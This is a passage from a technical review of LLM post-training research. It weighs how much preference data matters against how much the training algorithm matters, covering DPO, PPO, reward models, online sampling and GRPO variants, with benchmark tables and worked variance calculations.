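In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3 8B. The original recipe takes responses from a pool that includes models with 70 billion parameters or more, and rating them with GPT-4o costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B for every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B for every rejected one. They assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of having a judge compare the two. When they checked, GPT-4o's judgments matched this assumption about 80% of the time. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

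| Model or training data | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B itself | 57.5 | 77.7 | 17.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| + Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| + Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| + Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| + original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

The cheap pairs matched the expensive ones. The team behind Olmo 3 later used delta learning too.

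Qwen 3B is about as good as the SFT model on average, but it scores 63.1% on MATH against the SFT model's 31.2%, so ordinary learning from a better teacher could explain the rise in MATH to 42.6%. The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B are better evidence that answers from weaker models can improve a stronger one. Qwen 1.5B scores only 66.2% on GSM8K, 10 points below the SFT model, yet training the SFT model to prefer Qwen 1.5B's answers to the 0.5B model's raised its score by 3.8 points.

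Geng and colleagues then made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen model sizes. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected responses grew, then levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Better chosen responses also helped, but there was little further gain once the model writing them was as good as the one being trained. Two datasets, which paired chosen answers from the 72B model with rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, made the trained model worse, and both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable during training.

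Why should two bad teachers help a better student? The paper proves a simple case, in which each model is a linear classifier, represented by a direction in space. A classifier's accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the true one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the better teacher's direction minus the worse one's. That difference has a component in the true direction whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however poor both are. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles between the true direction and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. Training helps if

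$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n$$

where $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so $n$ is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and random teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training has to stop in time, though, or the student picks up the teachers' errors as well.

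The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models trained on similar text probably share many errors, so the result explains how delta learning can work but doesn't show that it will.

### Can both findings be right?

The formula from Pan and colleagues predicts delta learning. In an invented example, 30% of a model's answers to a prompt are good, compared with 20% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen responses would lower the model's share of good answers towards 20%. Under the formula with β = 1, the odds of a good answer are multiplied by (0.2/0.1)/(0.8/0.9) = 2.25, which raises the share from 30% to 49%. With β = 0.1, it rises to over 99%. The quality of the chosen responses limits the model's quality only in the special case where β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model.

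The same paper has a theorem that DPO can't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. This can't be strictly true of a language model, because all its responses depend on the same parameters. For example, the model that learned to write 81 headings was trained on responses with at most three.

The experiments also agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both teams found that some gap is necessary and that widening it further eventually brings little. What they disagree about is whether it helps to keep improving the chosen responses once they are as good as the model's own. Since both teams used DPO on the same SFT model, the explanation has to lie elsewhere. There are three plausible candidates:

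- **The benchmarks differ.** Pan and colleagues rely mostly on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks. Averaged over the five benchmarks that Pan's team report, better chosen responses are worth 4.4 points and worse rejected responses 2.3. That is a ratio of about two to one, down from nearly four to one on AlpacaEval alone.
- **The range of quality differs.** Some of the lower-ranked responses in Pan's experiments may be worse than the SFT model's own. Improving those should help on either account. It would be easy to check by scoring the SFT model's answers with the same reward model.
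- **The gaps differ in kind.** In Geng's data, a larger model always beats a smaller one from the same family, so the differences may point in a consistent direction. Pan's pairs combine responses from many unrelated models, and a given gap in reward may reflect accuracy in one pair and tone in the next.

The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. On AlpacaEval, training on Geng's weak pairs still scored 3.3 points higher than training on the original Tülu 3 pairs, although GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses higher (4.44 out of 5 versus 3.98).

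Djuhera and colleagues also tested filtering by the size of the reward gap, using HelpSteer3, a newer NVIDIA dataset. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest gaps lowered the average score by 1.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen. Keeping every pair on which FsfairX agreed with the label raised it by 0.7 and 0.4. The wide-gap filter may have done harm because it discarded more than half of the data, but the result fits the view that the direction of a preference matters more than its size once there is a clear difference.

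Delta learning also shows that the value of a dataset depends on the loss. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses from models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. SFT on the chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 64.5.

### Reward models

Reward models also learn from preference data, and they too can be trained with different objectives. These objectives are hard to compare fairly because they need different labels. A Bradley-Terry model needs comparisons between responses, while a regression model needs a rating for each one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA solved this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) by collecting both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Their annotators also recorded how strong each preference was, from 1 (slightly better)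 to 3 (much better).

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with each objective and tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is how often the model ranks the better response higher, averaged over four categories.

| Change | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| **Objective, same prompts and responses** | |
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
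| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| **Data, using the last objective** | |
| Keep pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed | 92.7 |
| Also keep outlying annotations | 92.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Cleaning the data added 1.4 points, about as much as the better objectives did. Most of these differences are close to the noise, since a score of about 92% on 2,985 prompts has a standard error of at least half a point. The team also used RewardBench to choose learning rates and checkpoints, which slightly inflates the highest scores.

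The best of their Bradley-Terry losses is hard to classify as either algorithm work or data work. It multiplies the standard loss by the strength of the preference, $m$:

$$-m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

As the paper points out, weighting the loss by preference strength is like repeating the stronger pairs in the dataset, so that a "much better" pair appears three times and a "slightly better" one appears once. The same improvement could have come from a new loss or a resampled dataset, but both require annotators to have recorded the strength of each preference.

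Differences between datasets were much larger than differences between training objectives. On the hardest chat category of RewardBench, Llama 3 70B scored no more than 60% after training on any of three older datasets, but above 80% with HelpSteer2. In the newer experiments, models trained with regression and Bradley-Terry objectives all scored between 78.5% and 85.7% on that category. HelpSteer2-Preference has fewer than 7,000 training pairs, so the improvement didn't come from dataset size. In October 2024, a refined version of the best model led a public ranking of more than 140 reward models.

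The source of the labels can also affect how good a reward model looks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included GPT-4's judgments, beat the NVIDIA model by 91.4% to 85.7% on the hardest chat category. Skywork's model led by 11 to 19 points on the parts where GPT-4 had decided the right answer, but the two models were within about 2 points of each other on the parts where people had decided it.

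When Wang and colleagues used their data to train a chat model, the algorithm mattered a great deal. Three versions of DPO scored between 52.6% and 52.9% on ArenaHard, slightly below the 55.7% that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had scored before training. PPO scored 58.6% and REINFORCE scored 85.0%. Longer answers don't fully explain the difference, because REINFORCE also led DPO by about 17 points on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The human labels don't explain REINFORCE's lead over PPO either, because both used the same prompts and reward model. But REINFORCE sampled four responses to every prompt, so the model also trained on different data, which it generated itself.

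## Can the two effects be separated?

Most post-training comparisons vary either the algorithm or the data and hold the other fixed. Djuhera and colleagues fixed the training procedure to compare datasets, and Gorbatovski and colleagues fixed the data to compare losses. Li ranked several design choices by importance but didn't vary the data. Such designs can't compare the sizes of the two effects or show whether the best algorithm depends on the dataset.

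### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

Ivison and colleagues ran the first broad study to vary both the algorithm and the data. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model trained with SFT, and scored each trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six category scores. The SFT model scored 56.8 overall.

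They first ran DPO on 14 preference datasets. Overall scores ranged from 51.5, for votes that Chatbot Arena released in 2024, to 61.0, for UltraFeedback. Nine of the 14 scores were between 56.2 and 58.1.

Low safety scores account for almost all of the low end of the range. Training on the 2024 votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, which suggests that Chatbot Arena's volunteers often preferred the more toxic answer. Across the other five categories combined, the model was slightly better than the SFT model. The 2023 Chatbot Arena votes came second to last overall with 54.7, but would rank fourth of the 14 if safety didn't count.

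UltraFeedback appears twice among the 14 because its ratings can be turned into pairs in two ways. Using each response's overall rating gave 60.3, and averaging its ratings on separate aspects gave 61.0. The strength of the models that wrote the responses made little difference. Ivison and colleagues drew three sets of 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one each from its strongest, middling and weakest models, and training on these sets gave 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. This fits delta learning better than the view that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model can be.

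The comparison of algorithms used five of the datasets, with the larger ones cut to 60,908 pairs. For each dataset, PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, and PPO's prompts came from that dataset too.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Average | DPO, coding only | PPO, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.00 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 55.30 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
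| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 | 57.85 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 58.55 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 61.60 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Average | 57.72 | 58.40 | 58.06 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, and a paired t-test on the five differences gives a p-value of about 0.04. The lead on any one dataset is less certain, since an appendix gives 61.7 instead of 62.2 for what it describes as the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback. PPO's advantage was also uneven, with a gain of 2.9 points on coding and a loss of 2.5 on truthfulness. Its lead on Chatbot Arena came from a 12-point gain in safety that outweighed losses in four other categories.

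The remaining two factors were the reward model and the prompts that PPO trains on. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised the overall score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results on GSM8K. Training the 13B reward model on about 260,000 pairs from six datasets, instead of UltraFeedback alone, improved its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8 but lowered the final model's score to 61.6. Adding maths and coding prompts lowered the overall score with each of the four reward models, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Prompts helped much only when they closely matched the test. With GSM8K's training questions and a 70B reward model, accuracy on GSM8K reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model.

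### How much of the variance is data?

The table of averages lets us divide the variation between dataset and algorithm. Let $x_{da}$ be the overall score for dataset $d$ with algorithm $a$, $\bar x_d$ and $\bar x_a$ the averages for each dataset and each algorithm, and $\bar x$ the average of all ten scores. Then

$$\sum_{d,a}(x_{da}-\bar x)^2 \;=\; 2\sum_d(\bar x_d-\bar x)^2 \;+\; 5\sum_a(\bar x_a-\bar x)^2 \;+\; \text{remainder}$$

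The overall average is 58.06. The five dataset averages differ from it by −1.06, −2.76, −0.21, 0.49 and 3.54. The squares of these differences add up to 21.56. Each dataset has two scores, so we double this to get the datasets' term, 43.11. The two algorithm averages each differ from the overall average by 0.34, so the algorithm's term is 10 × 0.34² = 1.16. The ten squared differences on the left add up to 44.78, so the remainder is 44.78 − 43.11 − 1.16 = 0.51.

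The dataset therefore accounts for 96.3% of the variance and the algorithm for 2.6%. The remaining 1.1% is partly interaction, meaning that PPO's lead varies from dataset to dataset, and partly noise. Interaction and noise can't be separated with only one run per combination.

### Why the shares mislead

The 96% figure depends heavily on which datasets are in the table. Without the best dataset, UltraFeedback, and the worst, Chatbot Arena, the total falls from 44.78 to 2.64. The dataset then accounts for 2.41 (91.3%) and the algorithm for 0.17 (6.3%), with a remainder of 0.06 (2.4%). The dataset still dominates, but the differences are small in absolute terms. The averages for the three remaining datasets span 1.6 points, and PPO's average lead is 0.3.

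The choice of algorithms matters even more. DPO and PPO are both successful and derive from the same objective, so there is little reason to expect a large difference between them. Suppose the table had a third algorithm that scored 5 points below DPO on every dataset, which is about how far the pointwise losses trailed the pairwise ones on chat with Llama 8B. The algorithm's share would rise to 60% and the dataset's would fall to 40%, even though nothing about DPO, PPO or the data had changed.

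Comparing shares of variance also exaggerates the contrast, because variance is based on squared differences. The gap between the best and worst dataset averages is about nine times PPO's average lead, but the dataset's share of the variance is 37 times the algorithm's.

The shares also depend on the benchmark. The same calculation on the coding scores gives 43% for the dataset, 37% for the algorithm and 20% for the remainder. The remainder is large mainly because DPO on Nectar scored 6 points below the SFT model on coding, while PPO on Nectar scored slightly above it. In this experiment, the algorithm mattered nearly as much as the dataset for coding, and a poor choice of either made the other more important.

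Interactions can be even larger when the starting model changes, which a table of results from one model can't show. Adding maths and coding prompts to PPO with the 70B reward model lowered the score of Llama 2 13B by 0.4 points. The same change lowered the score of Llama 3 8B by 6.9 points and left the model worse than before preference training.

Variance shares also don't measure compute. PPO on UltraFeedback took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, while DPO took 9 hours. If the runs used equal amounts of hardware, a team could run DPO nine times with the compute needed for one PPO run, enough to try most of the 14 datasets. Ivison and colleagues also tested a faster version of PPO that generates responses in larger batches. It took 12 hours, not counting reward model training, and scored 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0.

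The cost of data is harder to measure. Downloading UltraFeedback instead of Nectar is free, but someone had to write prompts, generate responses and pay for GPT-4's ratings. The dataset effect in the table is the benefit of choosing well among existing datasets. The return on building a new one could be much lower, since most of the 14 were mediocre.

### When PPO's lead is larger

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found much bigger advantages for PPO. They begin with a toy example in which a reference model gives each of two responses half of the time and never gives a third. In the only preference pair, the first response is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second response has zero probability, wherever the rest of the probability goes. A model that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90%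 of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO's KL penalty applies to whatever the model writes, so moving to the third response would make the penalty infinite.

In practice, reference models almost never assign a response a probability of exactly zero, but the example still shows a weakness in DPO. DPO evaluates the model only on responses in the dataset, while PPO evaluates it on responses the model generates.

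Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. If both responses to a prompt were safe, the more helpful one counted as preferred; otherwise the safer one did. The first DPO run and the first PPO run started from the same SFT model.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after more SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
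| … and without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| … and without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own responses, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after more SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO initially scored 44 points below PPO on safety, but better data and a better starting point closed that gap without any change to DPO's loss. Comparing only the first runs would therefore overstate how much PPO itself improves safety. DPO remained far less helpful than PPO, however, even when trained on fresh responses. Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe had discarded the only pairs whose labels recorded helpfulness.

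Xu and colleagues also found that PPO needs careful implementation. On the easiest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% within five attempts after SFT. A basic version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training raised it to 44.4%. DPO on the model's own programs scored 34.2%, so a comparison with basic PPO would have favored DPO. The improvements to PPO added 26 points, more than twice its final lead of 10 points over DPO.

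DPO may not have received the same care as PPO. On the harder CodeContest problems, the DPO model solved nothing and wrote meaningless snippets, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair test of the method. PPO's benefit also depended on model size. On the easiest APPS problems, PPO scored slightly below SFT with the 7B model, but 2.7 points above it at 13B and 5.8 points above it at 34B.

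### The same loss, online and offline

PPO and DPO differ both in their losses and in the responses they learn from, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible for a gap in performance. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed the first difference by using the IPO loss throughout. In the offline runs, the model learned from a fixed dataset. In the online runs, it generated new pairs of responses during training, and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose the better response in each pair.

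The models were small, mostly with 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judgment. Tang and colleagues compared how much each run improved at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, a measure of drift. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets. They had searched over settings only for the offline runs, which makes this result more convincing. However, they didn't equalize compute, and online training needs more.

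Next, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a fresh model on them offline. When the pairs stayed in their original order, training matched the online run except for small numerical differences between chips. Shuffling the pairs lightly did no harm, but shuffling them thoroughly removed most of the advantage on three of the four datasets. The model seems to need responses similar to those it would currently write, not just good coverage of possible responses.

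However, with plain SFT on the winning response of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The effect of data order therefore depends on the loss, which is part of the algorithm.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests when fresh responses help. In one artificial task, the reward favored the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely wrote. PPO did better when it sampled new responses more often. In another task, the best length was the average length in the data, about 200 tokens, and how often PPO sampled made almost no difference. Fresh responses thus matter most when training has to change the model a lot, and researchers who test on an easy task could conclude that offline data are enough.

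Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison with DPO in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and ruled out more possible explanations. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a pair. The loss, hyperparameters and number of training steps were the same as offline, and the reward model was trained on the same human preferences. Online DPO still performed better, and a further round of online training improved even a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

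This is puzzling, because sampling from a model can't create new information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues proved that online and offline training should give the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum. Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the reward model can learn to judge well from limited data. Online training then has to search only among the language models that would score well under some simple reward model.

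Some evidence suggests that online training has an advantage over DPO because judging a summary is easier than writing one. Reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO models trained on the same pairs. A reward model much smaller than the language model was also nearly as good at picking the best summary from a set. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the number of extra samples isn't a good explanation for the advantage. This evidence comes from one summarization task, and the advantage should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

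### Where data and algorithm overlap

The gains that Tang and Swamy measured count as data effects, since the loss never changed, but most researchers would call online DPO an algorithm. The replayed run shows that both descriptions are accurate, because online training is equivalent to offline training on a particular dataset in a particular order. In practice the two differ because that dataset doesn't exist until the online run has produced it. Some of PPO's 0.7-point lead in Ivison's table may also come from on-policy data, though the table lists the whole lead under the algorithm.

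Weighting examples in a loss overlaps with selecting them. In NVIDIA's reward models, weighting pairs by preference strength was like repeating the stronger ones, and a weight of zero would remove a pair. Tajwar and colleagues use such weights to describe two families of methods with one formula. Reward-weighted regression runs SFT on all the model's sampled responses but gives higher-scoring ones more weight. Best-of-N filters the responses by giving the best one a weight of 1 and the others 0.

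DPO also works like a data filter because it shrinks the weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In the gradient that Pan and colleagues reproduce, the weight is $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where Δ is again the gap between the two log-ratios. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches 5, the weight is below 1%, and the pair has almost no effect on training. The equivalence is even closer in their formula for DPO's optimum, which raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the power $1/\beta$. Halving β therefore has the same effect as collecting data in which that ratio is squared.

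Some losses filter the training data even though nobody designed them to. In GRPO, if the answers to a maths problem are all right or all wrong, each matches the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Online DPO with a correctness check skips the same problems, because it needs one right and one wrong answer to form a pair. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that this removed roughly half of the maths problems in each batch.

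The equivalence has limits. The weights DPO gives to training examples change as the model learns, so a filter applied once before training can't reproduce them. No weighting can supply a good response that is missing from the data. Filtering and reweighting are hard to tell apart, but collecting new human judgments is clearly data work.

Reward models also blur the boundary, because a change in the data can affect the language model entirely through a component of the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained the reward model on 260,000 pairs instead of 60,908, the language model never trained on the additional pairs. Its prompts, PPO loss and settings stayed the same, and only the scores of its responses changed.

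### A fairer experiment

A better experiment would run several algorithms on each of several datasets and treat the source of the responses, fixed or freshly sampled, as a third factor. DPO, IPO and SFT on the winning responses are good choices because they can run on either kind of data. The online half could also include PPO or GRPO. The datasets should have equal numbers of pairs and be ones that a competent team might choose, because one terrible dataset or one broken loss can determine how much of the variance is attributed to data and how much to algorithms.

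Tuning needs the same care. Ivison and colleagues searched for settings in pilot runs on only two datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's, then used those settings for every dataset. In a fair test, each combination would get the same total budget for tuning, generating responses, training any reward model and the final runs. Any budget saved by using DPO could go toward trying more settings. Labeling costs should count toward the total too, or at least appear in a separate column.

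Suppose the experiment has four datasets, four algorithms and two model sizes, with three final runs for each of the 32 combinations, for a total of 96 runs before any tuning. If we assume the overall score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is plausible for an average of 11 benchmarks, the difference between two algorithms at one model size has a standard error of about 0.2 points. A true difference of 0.7 points would be easy to detect.

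Detecting interactions takes many more runs. Comparing PPO's lead on one dataset with its lead on another involves four averages of three runs each, which gives a standard error of nearly 0.6 points. The largest such difference in Ivison's table is 1.1 points, so even this experiment could miss it. With ten final runs per combination, the standard error would fall to about 0.3. The experiment also needs at least two model sizes, because scale seems to increase some effects and reduce others. PPO's benefit on code grew with model size in Xu's experiments, while the harm from shuffling online data shrank with size on two of three tasks in Tang's.

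Lanchantin and colleagues come fairly close to this design. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on maths problems with checkable answers and on chat prompts scored by a reward model. For each task, they compared DPO on responses generated beforehand, DPO on responses refreshed every few steps, fully online DPO, and online GRPO. Each column in the table shows results from training on the matching task. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

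| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving DPO from offline to online added 5 points on maths, 30 on AlpacaEval and 12 on ArenaHard. Switching the loss from DPO to GRPO, with both online, changed the scores by −0.6, −7.9 and +3.9 respectively. The source of the responses mattered more than the loss, although the 8-point drop on AlpacaEval is not negligible. On maths, refreshing the responses only every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step, much as light shuffling did no harm in Tang's experiment.

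The choice of training task had the largest effect on maths. Online DPO on chat prompts lowered the MATH-500 score to 35.0, nearly 24 points below the same algorithm on maths problems. This comparison is as extreme as including a terrible dataset, since nobody would train only on chat to improve maths, and both the prompts and the source of the reward change. The study tests only one model, omits offline GRPO and doesn't compare different datasets for the same task, so it measures the effect of sampling much better than the effect of data quality.

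## Did reinforcement learning for reasoning repeat the pattern?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek had trained it with verifiable rewards and GRPO, and many researchers moved from modifying DPO to modifying GRPO. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind the DPO survey) reports that researchers had written hundreds of papers on reinforcement learning for language models by August. Much of the advice in these papers conflicts. For example, GRPO divides each advantage by a standard deviation, while a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step because it biases training.

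### GRPO on one problem

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the value model. Instead, the model answers the same problem several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expected score. With $G$ answers, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{SD}}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that answer, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and SD is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

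Suppose the model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the sensible steps in a wrong answer become less likely along with the mistake. GRPO applies PPO's clip to each token, averages over the tokens in each answer, and then averages over the eight answers. The original version also has a KL penalty, which many large training runs leave out.

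### What the variants change

Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation and by answer length. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. It doubles every advantage when four of eight answers are right, and triples them when only one is. Dividing by length gives each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer, so training puts little pressure on the model to keep wrong answers short.

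DAPO raises the upper limit of the clip from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 1% stops contributing once it reaches 1.2%, while a token that starts at 90% never reaches the limit. This makes it hard for rare tokens to become common, and the model's answers can become too alike. DAPO also counts every token in a group equally and penalizes answers that come close to the length limit. The algorithm includes a data filter too, which replaces problems on which all the answers are right or all are wrong.

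GSPO compares whole answers instead of single tokens. Its ratio is

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and it clips the answer as a unit. Averages move much less than single tokens do, so the limits are far tighter. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) uses 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it for GSPO, compared with 0.2 on both sides for GRPO.

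CISPO deals with clipped tokens, which stop contributing to the update in PPO and GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that with the limit at 1.2 this mostly affects words like "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new line of reasoning. CISPO caps the ratio $\rho$ and treats it as a fixed weight on each token:

$$\min(\rho,\, \epsilon_{\max})\; A \,\log \pi_\theta$$

Every token then keeps contributing, however far its probability has moved.

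### Comparisons under the same conditions

Liu and colleagues tested such changes one at a time on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained both base models and "aligned" ones, which had already been through post-training, on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard maths problems. Hardly any change helped in every setting. Raising the clip limit helped the aligned models but did little for the base models and sometimes harmed them. Counting tokens equally helped the base models, but the aligned models usually did better with GRPO's original averaging.

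The data also affected which formula worked. On easy problems, nearly all answers soon got the same reward, so the standard deviation shrank towards zero and dividing by it made training unstable. On hard problems, the division made little difference.

The team then combined two changes, equal weight for tokens and a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, and called the result Lite PPO. It beat both GRPO and DAPO on the base models. This favors simple algorithms, but it doesn't show that the choice of algorithm is unimportant, because GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed on the smaller base model. The published settings list only one random seed, and the shaded bands in the charts show fluctuations within a run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

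Several papers from 2026 compare algorithms only to check that their own proposal works with each one. Their authors have no obvious favorite among the standard algorithms, which makes the comparisons useful. In *TTVS* (2026), GRPO, DAPO and a third algorithm gave similar results on Qwen3-4B, and GRPO and DAPO both scored 36.7% on the AIME 2024 maths competition. In *CorrGRPO* (2026), DAPO averaged 50.7% on four coding benchmarks, CISPO 50.3%, and another variant, GDPO, 48.9%.

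*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces CoCA, which adapts the rewards to what the model can currently do. CoCA also adds self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, a set of health questions, and on a second benchmark, LLMEval.

| Algorithm | HealthBench | HealthBench, with CoCA | LLMEval | LLMEval, with CoCA |
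|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 44.3 | 48.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| DAPO | 45.2 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 53.4 |
| CISPO | 42.4 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 51.9 |

Without CoCA, the best and worst algorithms differ by 2.9 points on HealthBench and 1.9 on LLMEval. CoCA adds an average of 3.3 points on HealthBench and 2.0 on LLMEval, so it matters about as much as the choice of algorithm. It also changes the algorithms' ranking, with GSPO coming first on one benchmark and last on the other. CoCA isn't purely a data change, though, because self-distillation adds to both the training data and the loss.

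*TIER* (2026) goes further and concludes that "reward design drives performance rather than the optimization algorithm". Its experiment used GRPO, DAPO and a batch-normalized GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to use tools, all with the same reward. DAPO reached a reward of about 0.9 within 100 steps, GRPO stalled before catching up, and all three ended with high rewards. But because the experiment never varied the reward design, it can't show that reward design drives performance. The scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room for the algorithms to differ.

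A simple recipe can also compete with complicated ones. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with ordinary GRPO plus DAPO's higher clip limit, using the same settings throughout. One model averaged 54.9% on nine maths benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which starts from the same model and has nine training stages. The other scored 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for QuestA, which gives the model partial solutions as hints. JustRL used about half as much compute as either. The recipes also differed in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

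### Higher ceilings and faster learning

A short experiment can't distinguish a method that ends up better from one that only learns faster. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this problem. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 maths problems, minus 1,000 that they held out for testing. They then fitted a curve to the pass rate $R$ on the held-out problems after an amount of compute $C$:

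$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A change can raise the ceiling but slow early learning, as happened when the team let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000.

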